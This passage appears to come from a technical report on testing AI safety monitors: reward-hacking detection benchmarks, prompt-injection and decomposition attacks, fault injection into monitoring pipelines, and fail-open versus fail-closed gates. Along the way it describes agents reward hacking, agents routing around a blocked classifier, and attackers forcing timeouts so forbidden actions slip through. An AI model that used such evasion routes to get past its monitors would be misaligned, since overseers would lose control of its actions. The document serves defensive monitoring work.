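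| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Claude Opus 5's average F1 is lower than both its average precision and its average recall, which can happen only if it missed hacking commands in some transcripts and flagged non-hacking commands in others. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest recall, but nearly half of what it flagged were not hacking commands.

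Recall of 72.6% probably understates how often Claude Opus 5 would have alerted someone to a hack. One transcript has 383 hacking commands. A monitor that found a quarter of them would score 25% on that transcript, but a reviewer who looked at any command it found would probably find the rest. Many other transcripts have only one hacking command, so recall on each of them is either 0% or 100%.

A more serious gap is that all 169 transcripts contain a hack, so although the monitor could answer that a session was honest, that answer was always wrong. HackBench measures how often a monitor picks the wrong command in a dishonest transcript, but gives no false-positive rate for honest ones.

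### Which hacks never made it into the set

Models did much of the work of building HackBench, and some were also tested on it. GPT-5.5 produced some of the transcripts, audited the planted hacks and then served as a monitor. A planted hack that neither auditor recognised as cheating would presumably have been excluded, even if it was valid, so the benchmark favours hacks that a model can recognise once they are pointed out.

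But recognising a hack is much easier than finding one. When the two auditors judged the inserted commands, they worked one transcript at a time and knew which commands to look at. As monitors, they had to find the hacking commands themselves, and they found only 55% and 58% of them.

The selection problem is worse for the 41 natural hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts in chunks, and people checked only the candidates it found, so the sample excludes any hack it missed. Measured recall on these hacks is therefore likely to be too high, particularly for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. An unbiased sample would require people to read whole transcripts chosen at random, which is slow at a million characters each.

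It would still be useful to know whether monitors did better on the planted hacks than on the natural ones, but the published scores pool the two. Planted hacks make up 76% of the set, so Claude Opus 5's pooled recall is consistent with 80% on planted hacks and 50% on natural ones, but also with 70% on planted hacks and 81% on natural ones. Li and colleagues have released the transcripts, so others should be able to work out recall separately for each kind.

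### Flagged at all, at the right step, or in time

By the loosest standard, a monitor catches a violation if it flags the transcript anywhere. HackBench more strictly requires the monitor to flag the right command. If it flags the wrong one, a reviewer with 264 commands to look through may see honest work there and dismiss the alert. Neither standard considers timing, but a gate has failed if it flags the right command only after that command has run.

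*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timing on two types of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the agent encounters a hostile instruction in something it reads, such as an email. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Pramod and colleagues took published task sequences and the openings of recorded runs, and had a language model, Gemma 4, write the rest, including the tool outputs. Li and colleagues instead edited finished transcripts.

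Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which runs from the agent's first message that commits to a harmful action to the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. Only the monitor's first flag counts. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early, one at message 67 is in time, and one at message 71 is late. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks and two for injections.

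The monitors rated messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results for four of the monitors, with Gemma 4 as the underlying model:

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: flagged at all | Decomposition: in the window | Injection: flagged at all | Injection: in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
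| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The content of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages that a first model call quotes from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On decomposition attacks, the monitors that judge actions flagged most of the harmful transcripts, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 33% to 50% of them. Nearly all the rest came too early.

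Pramod and colleagues count a flag raised before the first harmful step as an error, because it would interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything wrong. Such a flag can still be useful in a decomposition attack, where the user is the attacker and stopping the session early prevents the harm. Of 21 early flags that the researchers inspected, many fell on preparatory steps, and one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. That flag was correct only by luck, and the monitor would presumably flag an innocent user in the same way.

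The window figures are also less exact than they look. Claude Opus 5 marked where each decomposition window opened. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the transcripts independently, it marked the same message in only 27. Giving the monitors a grace period of four messages before the window opens raises their scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring, and fixing the thresholds in advance lowers Gemma 4's in-window scores on decomposition attacks by about 12 points on average.

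The three standards give very different scores for the same monitor, even with generous allowances. A team that reviews transcripts overnight can accept a poor window score if the monitor identifies the right step. For a gate on irreversible actions, the share of violations flagged in time is the number to report.

### Why each violation needs a benign twin

The monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of decomposition attacks, but it was barely better than guessing on injections, with an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. When Pramod and colleagues told the monitor to rate only the agent's actions in the same conversations, the AUC rose to 0.985.

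The content monitor failed because of how Pramod and colleagues chose the harmless transcripts. Each contains a hostile instruction, just as the harmful ones do, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that reacts to hostile text will flag both kinds. If the harmless transcripts had been ordinary sessions, the same monitor would probably have looked excellent.

A harmless case like this is a benign twin, which matches a violation in everything except the harm. Pramod and colleagues also made twins for the decomposition attacks by copying a harmful transcript up to a certain point and having the agent refuse there. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the twins with most of the underlying models, although they were supposed to stay under 10%. The content monitor rated the refusal itself at 8 or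 more out of 10 with all but one of the models.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the monitor's specification. A monitor meant to find malicious users should flag a harmful request even when the agent refuses it, but one meant to stop the agent from doing harm should not flag a refusal. A team has to settle the specification before it labels the twins, or it won't be able to interpret its false-positive rate.

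#### Monitors that missed nothing

Recall can be badly misleading on its own, as *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) shows in a setting quite different from misuse. Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games, managing a simulated web service and compiling a daily report, and improve them over repeated trials. In some versions, the agents also wrote runtime checks, which test at every step whether the program's assumptions still hold. The researchers then changed the environment but not the program, which they describe as mutation analysis applied to the environment. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its earlier score.

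The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed at least half of the failures in four of the five tasks. One of these misses closely resembles the case of the ledger that could never raise its alert. In a submarine game, the program had to rescue divers, and a check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When Cao and colleagues made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the checks raised no alarm.

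Cao and colleagues also asked the agents that had written the 40 submarine programs to write separate monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. These monitors caught all 295 failures, but they also raised an alarm in 99.8% of the episodes in which nothing had changed.

When the agents were further instructed to keep only measurements whose ranges also held on normal episodes they had set aside, the false-alarm rate barely changed, to 99.6%. Yet each monitor had raised no alarms in its agent's own final test, typically on six normal episodes. Six clean results in a row would be almost impossible at a 99.6% false-alarm rate, so the agents had almost certainly fitted the monitors to those episodes. Harmless cases are a fair test only if the monitor's developer has never tuned it on them.

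#### How close the match has to be

Cao and colleagues had a second set of harmless cases, in which they changed the game but the program kept working. Three of the detectors they tried on the submarine game compare as follows:

| Detector | Failures missed | Alarms when nothing changed | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 52% | 21% | 23% |
| A monitor that learns the normal range of many statistics | 5% | 3% | 69% |
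| A rule that fires when rescues fall below half the usual number | 7% | 5% | 11% |

The second detector fires on any change, and in practice most changes may be harmless. The simple rule on rescues misses slightly more failures but is far better at telling a failure from a harmless change. The second detector would seem the best of the three if unchanged episodes were the only harmless cases in the test. Unchanged episodes are a poor comparison for failures because they lack both the change and the failure itself.

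That simple rule works because it checks whether the program is achieving its purpose, and Codex could write such checks itself once it was told why they mattered. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that the agent would be called back to make repairs only if a check failed. With new submarine programs, the share of failures missed fell from 69% to 6%, while alarms on unchanged episodes rose only from 6% to 10%. All 16 new programs checked that rescues were still happening. Three open-weight models given a similar paragraph for the daily-report task still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

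HackBench doesn't include harmless twins of its planted hacks, but its method could produce them. A model would insert a harmless command at the same point in the same transcript and repair the later output in the same way. This editing may leave traces, such as a command that differs in style from those around it or a small inconsistency in the repaired output. A monitor that reacts to these traces would flag the twin as well as the hack. Unmatched honest transcripts can't reveal this problem, but they do give an ordinary false-positive rate. Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 agent runs for testing model-based judges, includes 154 clean runs, enough to measure a 10% false-positive rate to within about five percentage points.

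When each planted violation has a twin, it makes sense to score a monitor by the number of pairs in which it flags the violation but not the twin. Suppose a monitor flags 70 of 100 planted violations and 60 of their twins. It must have flagged both members of at least 30 pairs, so it failed to distinguish the violation from the twin in those pairs. The ledger developer's other monitor blocked harmful and harmless sessions about equally often, so it would score no better than one that flagged sessions at random.

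### Fixing the monitor and testing it again

Once a team has fixed a monitor using the attacks it missed, the team can't use the same attacks to measure the improvement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, therefore held some attacks back when it tested Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts, in three datasets covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on the held-back attacks, which Anthropic never had access to.

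On this held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The two results are roughly consistent, since half of 12% plus 2% of the other 88% is almost 8%.

A team has to rerun the whole set of attacks after each change, including the attacks that the monitor already caught. If it re-tested only the missed attacks, it would see the improvement but not learn that the fix had made the monitor miss attacks it used to catch.

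The held-out results are good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks it had already seen. They are weaker evidence about attacks from anyone else, because the same company ran both rounds within two weeks and probably thought of similar attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

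Anthropic's account of the pilot also doesn't give false-positive rates before and after the fix. Those rates matter because a classifier can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything. Extra context about a repository could improve both error rates, but showing that would require a held-out set of benign twins.

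## Breaking parts of the monitoring pipeline while it runs

A miss rate measured on planted attacks, such as the 7% for auto mode, describes a classifier that is running and responding. If the classifier times out, the outcome depends on other code, such as the retry logic, the queue and the gate's default. Planted attacks alone rarely trigger that code, so a team has to test it by injecting faults into the running pipeline.

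### How chaos engineering works

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), written by engineers at the streaming company Netflix, describes the standard method. Engineers first choose a measurable output that shows whether the whole system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of users who start a video each second, which varies slowly and predictably over the day. The engineers predict that this output will stay normal during a certain fault, inject the fault for one group of users but not for a control group, and compare the two groups.

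One example is a video streaming company's bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should still be able to play the video from the beginning. To test this, engineers make every request to the service fail for a small share of users and check that these users start as many videos as the control group. If they start fewer, the engineers have found a weakness while disrupting only that small share. Engineers call the part of a system that an experiment can harm the experiment's blast radius.

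Netflix later built a platform to automate the method. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the bookmarks experiment in which each group contains 1% of users and has its own small set of servers. The platform injects only errors and delays, but these imitate many other faults. From outside, a bad code release usually looks like errors, and a server that is short of memory looks slow. Netflix built the platform largely because timeouts and fallbacks run less often than the normal path through the code, so engineers have less reason to trust them.

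A gate's response to a missing verdict is a fallback of this kind, but Netflix's measure of success would be misleading here. The nearest equivalent to video starts is the number of tasks the agents complete per hour. If the classifier fails and the gate lets everything through, that number will hold steady or even rise, and the experiment will look like a success. A team testing a gate also has to measure the share of planted violations that the pipeline stops.

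### Faults that leave plausible data behind

Most fault injection work on AI agents breaks the tools or model connections that the agents rely on. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and broke their tools in five ways. With three repetitions of each combination, there were 225 runs, or 45 per fault:

| What the tool does | Correct answer | Wrong answer, no warning | Timeout | Error message |
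|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies slowly | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot be reached | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Never replies | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Returns obvious garbage | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns a slightly wrong value | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

Slightly wrong values did the most hidden damage. (Iannillo's text gives 26 wrong answers for this fault, but the outcome counts add up to 24.) When a tool returned garbage, the agents usually noticed and worked the answer out themselves. The 15 correct answers in the "never replies" row don't show that the agents can handle that fault, because in all of them the agent never called the broken tool.

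The tasks are tiny and the models are old, but newer work has the same pattern. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations with faulty tools. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests in which tools failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which tools returned bad data.

AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, interferes with the replies that an agent gets from its language model. Its developers tried its 65 fault configurations on five agent systems with four models. Agents detected crashes such as server errors and retried. The most harmful single fault was truncation, which cuts a reply to 30% of its length. Attempts to diagnose it from the agent's output succeeded only 4.3% of the time. On the project's page, the developers conclude that an agent system's design determines its robustness, not its model. Their figures support this for the worst system,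 a fixed pipeline of steps that lost 46 to 49 percentage points on a coding benchmark with every model, but the order of the other three systems on that benchmark changes from model to model.

Many short faults do little harm because the agent can try again. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran 1,280 episodes with older models and injected faults such as timeouts and rate limits into some of the episodes. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta attributes the difference to the simpler agent's retry logic, but with so few faults it could easily be due to chance.

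A delay in one step can slow the rest of a run, though. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that records each step of a multi-agent run and can inject a fault at any step. They delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The run took 48 seconds longer on average, and delaying one message between agents added an average of 59 seconds. The medians were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average, and some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation between runs. The toolkit can also drop or truncate messages, but the published experiments use only delays.

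#### Silent failures between agents

The largest of these studies, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), injected faults with an interceptor that changed, delayed or removed messages between agents. It used 100 tasks from areas such as online shopping and software repair, with three workflow designs and three model configurations. In one design, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and a final agent makes the decision.

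Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. A failure counts as silent if the workflow carried on after the fault without rejecting anything or stopping. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, and the rate depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
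| The content was wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived again | 10.0% |
| A request never arrived | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrived, or missed its deadline | 0% |

In one run, the worker's message lacked three required pieces of evidence, but it was validly formatted and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, and the run failed only because the task also required the evidence. This requirement probably inflates the number of failures from missing content. Anyone building a monitor should still be concerned that the verifier accepted an incomplete message, which the requirement doesn't explain. The complete records cover only about two thirds of all failures, so the overall figure of 20.7% is less certain than the differences between faults.

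One of the workflow designs had a second path that carried a copy of the evidence directly to the last agent. It completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, while the other two designs completed about 3%. The interceptor never touched that copy, so the experiment more or less guaranteed this design an advantage. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues found that recovering lost evidence works only if the fault leaves at least one path intact. Similarly, a backup copy of an agent's logs helps a monitor only if the same fault cannot destroy both copies.

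Zhou and colleagues also injected faults into the network itself, and 36% of those faults produced none of the symptoms they tracked. Corrupted network packets, for example, never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. Because network faults may never reach the monitor, a team testing how its monitor handles bad input should alter the transcript or verdict directly.

### From agents that cope to monitors that fire

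These studies mostly test whether an agent can still finish its task, which it can do even when its monitor has stopped working. A high robustness score therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards work. The verifier that accepted incomplete evidence is more relevant to safety monitoring, although it was checking the quality of work and had no forbidden actions to catch.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) broke a safeguard directly. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, runs five multi-agent applications on five inputs each, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types, for a total of 275 recorded runs. In one fault type, a bypassed guardrail, the injector overrides a policy check so that the record shows "pass" for a request the check should have blocked. Five language models then read each record without the fault labels and ranked the faults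 that might explain it.

The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% by chance. Every model listed a failed tool call among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases, because the record contains an explicit error. No model listed the bypassed guardrail among its top three in more than one of 25 cases, and the models usually concluded that nothing was wrong.

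Showing the models a normal run on the same input didn't help. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail also passes a benign input in the normal run, so the two records look alike. But this conflicts with their definition of the fault, which requires a request that the guardrail should block. If the guardrail passed the same request in the normal run, either the request was harmless and the override changed nothing, or the guardrail missed a harmful request even without the override. The near-zero scores may reflect the test cases as much as the models. A team can avoid this problem by first confirming that the safeguard blocks the planted request when nothing is broken.

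Even with better test cases, a "pass" in the log is weak evidence that a check ran. A team could store an identifier for the classifier call behind each verdict, or send a sample of passed actions to a second classifier.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) comes closer to what a safety team needs. It proposes injecting faults into an agent's services and memory while a policy layer allows, rewrites or blocks each of the agent's actions. The framework would count how often the layer made each decision and how often the system contained the fault. The paper reports no experiments.

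### The precedent in cloud monitoring

Cloud engineers also depend on alerts that they rarely see fire, and they have a more direct way to test them. Borges, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Informed and Assessable Observability Design Decisions in Cloud-native Microservice Applications*, present a tool called Oxn that injects a fault into an application and measures how visible the fault is in the monitoring data. Oxn can also change the monitoring settings between experiments, so engineers can weaken the monitoring on purpose and see whether they still detect the same fault. This combines fault injection with something like mutation testing. Borges and Werner (2025), in *Continuous Observability Assurance in Cloud-Native Applications*, note that some of these settings significantly affect how quickly engineers detect a fault, although developers often choose them ad hoc.

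Early versions of Oxn checked the data for faults only after an experiment had finished. The extension in *Validating Alerts in Cloud-Native Observability* (2025) tests live alerts by running the application with its real alerting rules and comparing the time each alert fires with the times of the injected faults. This shows which alerts are true and how long detection takes. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) applies a similar design to an earlier stage of the pipeline. It injects 13 kinds of fault into services that coding agents wrote and checks whether the logs contain any sign of them.

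This is the closest precedent for testing an agent's monitors, because the experiment scores the alert itself. But a cloud alert is supposed to detect the injected fault, while a safety monitor is supposed to detect a violation that happens during the fault. A safety team therefore has to plant a violation and break a component at the same time, then check for a separate alert about each.

### Faults to inject into a monitoring pipeline

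The table shows these faults adapted to the stages of a monitoring pipeline. The expected behaviour is partly a design choice, so a team should write down what it expects before injecting any faults.

| Fault | How to inject it | Expected behaviour | Observation that shows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost logs | Drop some of a test session's records | A gap in the record numbers raises an alert | The agent took more actions than the log contains, and nobody hears of it |
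| Truncated log | Cut a transcript just before the planted violation | The pipeline marks the transcript as incomplete | The transcript gets an ordinary low score |
| Classifier timeout | Withhold the classifier's reply | The gate blocks the action and records that it had no verdict | The planted violation runs |
| Malformed verdict | Return an empty reply, or half of one | The gate accepts only a complete, valid "allow" | The gate reads the reply as "allow" |
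| Full queue | Send more transcripts than the monitor can score | Transcripts wait, and the agents pause if the wait gets too long | The queue discards transcripts without a record |
| Changed model version | Put a different model behind the classifier's address | The pipeline notices the change and reruns its tests | Verdicts continue under the new model with no new tests |
| Undelivered alert | Accept the alert but don't pass it on | After a set time without a reply, the alert goes out by a second route | The dashboard shows "sent", but no person has seen the alert |

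Truncated logs are worth testing early. Agents handled missing data much better than incomplete but plausible data, and a monitor is even less likely to notice that something is missing. If the log ends before the violation, the monitor receives the same transcript an honest session would produce, so a better classifier won't help. Detecting the truncation requires a check outside the classifier on how long the transcript should be, such as a separate count of the agent's actions.

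Models also return malformed verdicts when no one has injected a fault. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one of the models reading the records, Qwen3.5-9B, produced no usable answer in 33% of cases because its reasoning reached the output length limit. Doubling the limit barely helped. A gate that used such a model would fall back on its default for a missing verdict in a third of its decisions.

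### A worked example: the classifier times out

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a gate checks an agent's shell commands with a classifier that normally replies within two seconds. If the classifier hasn't replied after ten seconds, the gate tries once more and then falls back on its default, which the team believes is to block.

The team needs a planted violation and a benign twin. In the violation, the agent proposes to delete a backup folder the user never mentioned. The twin uses the same command, but the user has asked for the deletion. The folder is a decoy, so nothing is lost if the command runs. As with weakened rules, the team can submit both cases to the gate without running an agent.

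The team predicts that when the classifier doesn't reply, no unauthorised deletion will run, the gate will record each missing verdict, and an engineer will get an alert within five minutes. To inject the fault, the team places an interceptor between the gate and the classifier, where it withholds replies for the test sessions only. The interceptor should also be in place for runs without a fault, passing everything through unchanged, to show whether it causes problems itself. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) includes a null setting of this kind in its injection tool.

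The number of deletions that ran might look like this:

| Command | Classifier working | Classifier silent, gate fails open | Classifier silent, gate fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletion | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Authorised deletion | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The runs with a working classifier confirm that the gate normally stops this violation. Without them, 20 deletions out of 20 might only mean that the classifier never recognised the violation, even when it was working. The authorised deletions show how often failing closed blocks legitimate actions, since a gate that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

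The team should check whether the folder still exists to determine whether a deletion ran. The gate's log is part of what they are testing, and it could record a block after the command had already run. This happens if the gate starts the command while waiting for the verdict and cannot cancel it in time.

#### Other ways for a classifier to fail

A gate may fail closed when the classifier refuses a connection and fail open when it returns an empty reply, because different code handles the two. The team should repeat the experiment with a refused connection, an error code, an empty reply and a reply that breaks off halfway. It should also test replies that arrive just inside and just outside the limit, at nine and eleven seconds. A "block" verdict that arrives after a gate has failed open can no longer stop the action, but it should still raise an alert.

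Which calls fail also matters. AgentChaos can inject a fault once, on every call, on the first three calls, or on a random 30% of calls. A gate that retries will hide a single failure but may do badly when many calls fail at random, because each retry adds load to a classifier that is already failing.

Finally, the team should restore the classifier and run both commands again. Basiri and colleagues describe a failure at Netflix in which a cache stored a temporary error and kept returning it to other clients. A gate that cached a default "allow" in the same way would stay open after the classifier recovered.

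### What it costs to fail open or closed

Let *v* be the chance that the classifier returns no verdict on a violation, and *m* its miss rate when it does return one. The gate's overall miss rate is

$$\text{fail open: } v + (1-v)\,m \qquad\qquad \text{fail closed: } (1-v)\,m$$

For harmless actions the formulas swap places. If the chance of no verdict is *h* and the classifier's false-positive rate is *f*, then a gate that fails open blocks (1 − *h*)*f* of them, and a gate that fails closed blocks *h* + (1 − *h*)*f*. With a miss rate of 10%, a false-positive rate of 1% and the same chance of no verdict for both kinds of action, the results are:

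| Chance of no verdict | Miss rate, fail open | Miss rate, fail closed | False positives, fail open | False positives, fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 33% | 39.7% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 33.7% |

Violations may be much more likely than harmless actions to go without a verdict, so the choice can matter even if the classifier is down for only a minute or two a day, as in the first row. Someone who wants to get a forbidden action past the gate can pad the input until the classifier times out, or wait for an outage. Very long sessions are also more likely to overwhelm a classifier, and they give an agent more opportunities to do something forbidden. If an attacker can cause a timeout at will, *v* is close to 1 and a gate that fails open offers almost no protection.

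Failing closed causes problems that the false-positive rate doesn't measure. During an outage every agent behind the gate stops at once, and some will stop in the middle of an operation that is dangerous to leave unfinished, such as moving a database. Users who lose an afternoon's work may switch the gate off permanently. A blocked agent may also look for a way around the classifier, such as the direct file edits in Ji and colleagues' test. An experiment on a gate that fails closed should therefore include some runs with a real agent, to see what it does after being blocked.

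A gate can have different defaults for different actions. During an outage, it could let an agent continue reading files, hold reversible actions until the classifier returns, and block the rest. It could also ask the user for approval, as auto mode does after repeated blocks, but in a long outage users would get many requests, which they may approve without much thought.

A monitor that reads transcripts after the fact cannot block actions, so its closest equivalent to failing open is discarding the transcripts that arrive while it is down. The alternative is to keep them, score them later, and pause the agents if the backlog grows past a limit. Without that limit, the monitor can score every transcript and still raise its alerts too late to prevent any harm.

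### Limits on running this in production

Basiri and colleagues argue for running experiments on the live system even when a complete test copy exists, because the copy always differs somewhere. For a gate, the difference might be a timeout that someone changed only in production. To limit the risk to customers, Netflix's platform runs experiments only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, when engineers are at work, and stops them automatically if too many customers are affected. All experiments together may involve at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic away from a failing region.

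In *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025) use language models to plan and run the whole chaos engineering cycle, but they restrict their system to development environments because of security concerns.

Netflix's traffic limit is too loose for a safety gate. If the bookmarks experiment goes wrong, some customers cannot watch a video, but if a gate fails open, every real session in the experiment runs without protection, even if that is only 1% of sessions. The team should therefore inject the fault only into sessions that it created itself, with decoys as targets. This works for a withheld reply or a malformed verdict, but a full queue or a changed model affects everyone who shares the component, so the team should run those experiments on a separate copy of the pipeline.

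The automatic stop also needs a data source that the experiment cannot break. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the platform counts successful and failed video starts through a separate channel that updates every second. In the deletion example, a small program that watches the decoy folder could end the experiment at the first unauthorised deletion, even if the gate's logs and alerts have failed.

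The interceptor is itself a danger, because an agent or attacker who learned of the marker that makes the classifier stop responding for one session could use it to get around the gate. The internal flag at Anthropic that switched off both blocking and logging shows how much traffic such an exception can hide. The marker should expire after a few minutes and work only for test accounts, and a separate log should record each use.

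Results also go out of date as the pipeline changes. Netflix repeats its largest exercise, a simulated loss of a whole region, about once a month, and AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends that teams running agents inject faults at least that often. A team should repeat the timeout experiment whenever it changes the gate's model, timeout or retry rule. A monitor could still be down for weeks between experiments, so the team needs a lightweight test signal that it can send through the pipeline much more often.

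## Scheduled test signals and the time a dead monitor goes unnoticed

The simplest way to check a live monitor is to send it scheduled harmless inputs that it should flag according to its specification. If the alert arrives, the path from input to alert works, and if not, someone investigates. Antivirus programs and spam filters have had such standard inputs for decades.

### The antivirus test file

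In the early 1990s, antivirus researchers wrote a harmless 68-character program for EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, and built their products to react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive and inside a nested one, to test how many layers a scanner checks. For an agent monitor, an equivalent test might plant the same forbidden command in the main agent's session, in a subagent's session, and at the end of a very long transcript.

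The file shows only that a scanner is present and "awake", according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper from AMTSO, the antivirus industry's testing standards body. Scanners recognise the file by a fixed rule. The file must start with the 68 characters, have nothing but white space after them, and be at most 128 bytes long. A program could apply this rule without being able to recognise any real virus.

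EICAR's original rule required only that a test file begin with the test string. A worm then appeared that began with the string, and many antivirus products reported it as the harmless test file. EICAR tightened the definition in 2003. An agent monitor would have the same weakness if its pipeline dismissed every alert that contained a test marker, because an agent could copy the marker. A team can instead keep test alerts from wasting reviewers' time by using a list of test sessions stored where no agent can read it.

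### When the test passes and the filter is off

The equivalent for spam filters is a test string called GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email. In *The GTUBE*, Apache SpamAssassin asks developers of spam filters to add a rule that recognises it. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules. In an older list of its scores, GTUBE gets 1,000 points, while ordinary rules add a few at most. If someone accidentally raised the threshold from 5 points to 500, the filter would still catch the test message but let nearly all real spam through.

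A monitor can catch a test signal without running its ordinary checks, so a passing test may not show that those checks work. In the mailing-list thread *Skip spam check for authenticated (SASL) users howto with postfix?*, Kletschke (2024) describes setting the spam filter Rspamd to skip its checks for logged-in users, then testing the setting by sending GTUBE, a standard spam-filter test message, from a logged-in account. Rspamd rejected the message, although its log showed that it had run none of its 175 regular-expression rules. The setting may have switched the rules off, or the GTUBE match may have ended the scan before they ran. Kletschke later worked out that Rspamd checks for GTUBE regardless of such settings, so testing the setting would require more realistic spam.

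A model-based monitor can fail in the same way. If its code checks for a reserved string before calling the classifier, the test alert will arrive every day even if the classifier has rated everything as safe for a month. To test the classifier, a signal has to reach it and require the same judgement as a real violation. One suitable signal is the decoy from the timeout experiment, in which an agent proposes to delete a backup folder that the user never mentioned. The team should vary the folder's name and the wording so that the monitor can't return a cached verdict instead of running the classifier.

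If the gate fails closed, it will block the planted deletion even when the classifier is dead. The daily test therefore also needs a matching harmless action, which the gate will allow only if the classifier is working.

### An alert that always fires

People soon stop reading an alert that arrives every day, and then they may not notice when it stops. Cloud engineers deal with this by making the alert's absence raise the alarm. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes an alert of this kind for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, and PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* explains how to set one up:

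1. An engineer writes an alerting rule that consists of a constant, so the alert always fires.
2. The alerting system sends this alert to an outside service every few minutes.
3. If the alert is late, the outside service notifies the engineer.

The service that receives the test signal has to be external because the alerting software itself, or the whole organisation's internet connection, could fail. The database product described in Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* instead sends its always-firing alert to a null receiver to reduce noise. People can still check that the alert is firing, but it no longer tests whether notifications reach anyone.

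A constant rule needs no data, so this alert would keep firing even if an agent's logs stopped arriving or the classifier stopped running. A safety team can cover those stages by combining the two methods. It sends a planted violation through the pipeline every day, and an outside service checks that the resulting alert arrives. A break anywhere between capture and delivery then shows up as a missing alert, but only if it is on the signal's route. For example, a signal from an ordinary account would not have revealed the problem with Anthropic's internal flag.

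### Test inputs for AI safety classifiers

An older version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made Claude refuse to continue, so that they could check how their applications handled a refusal. The string was not meant to test whether the classifiers behind real refusals worked.

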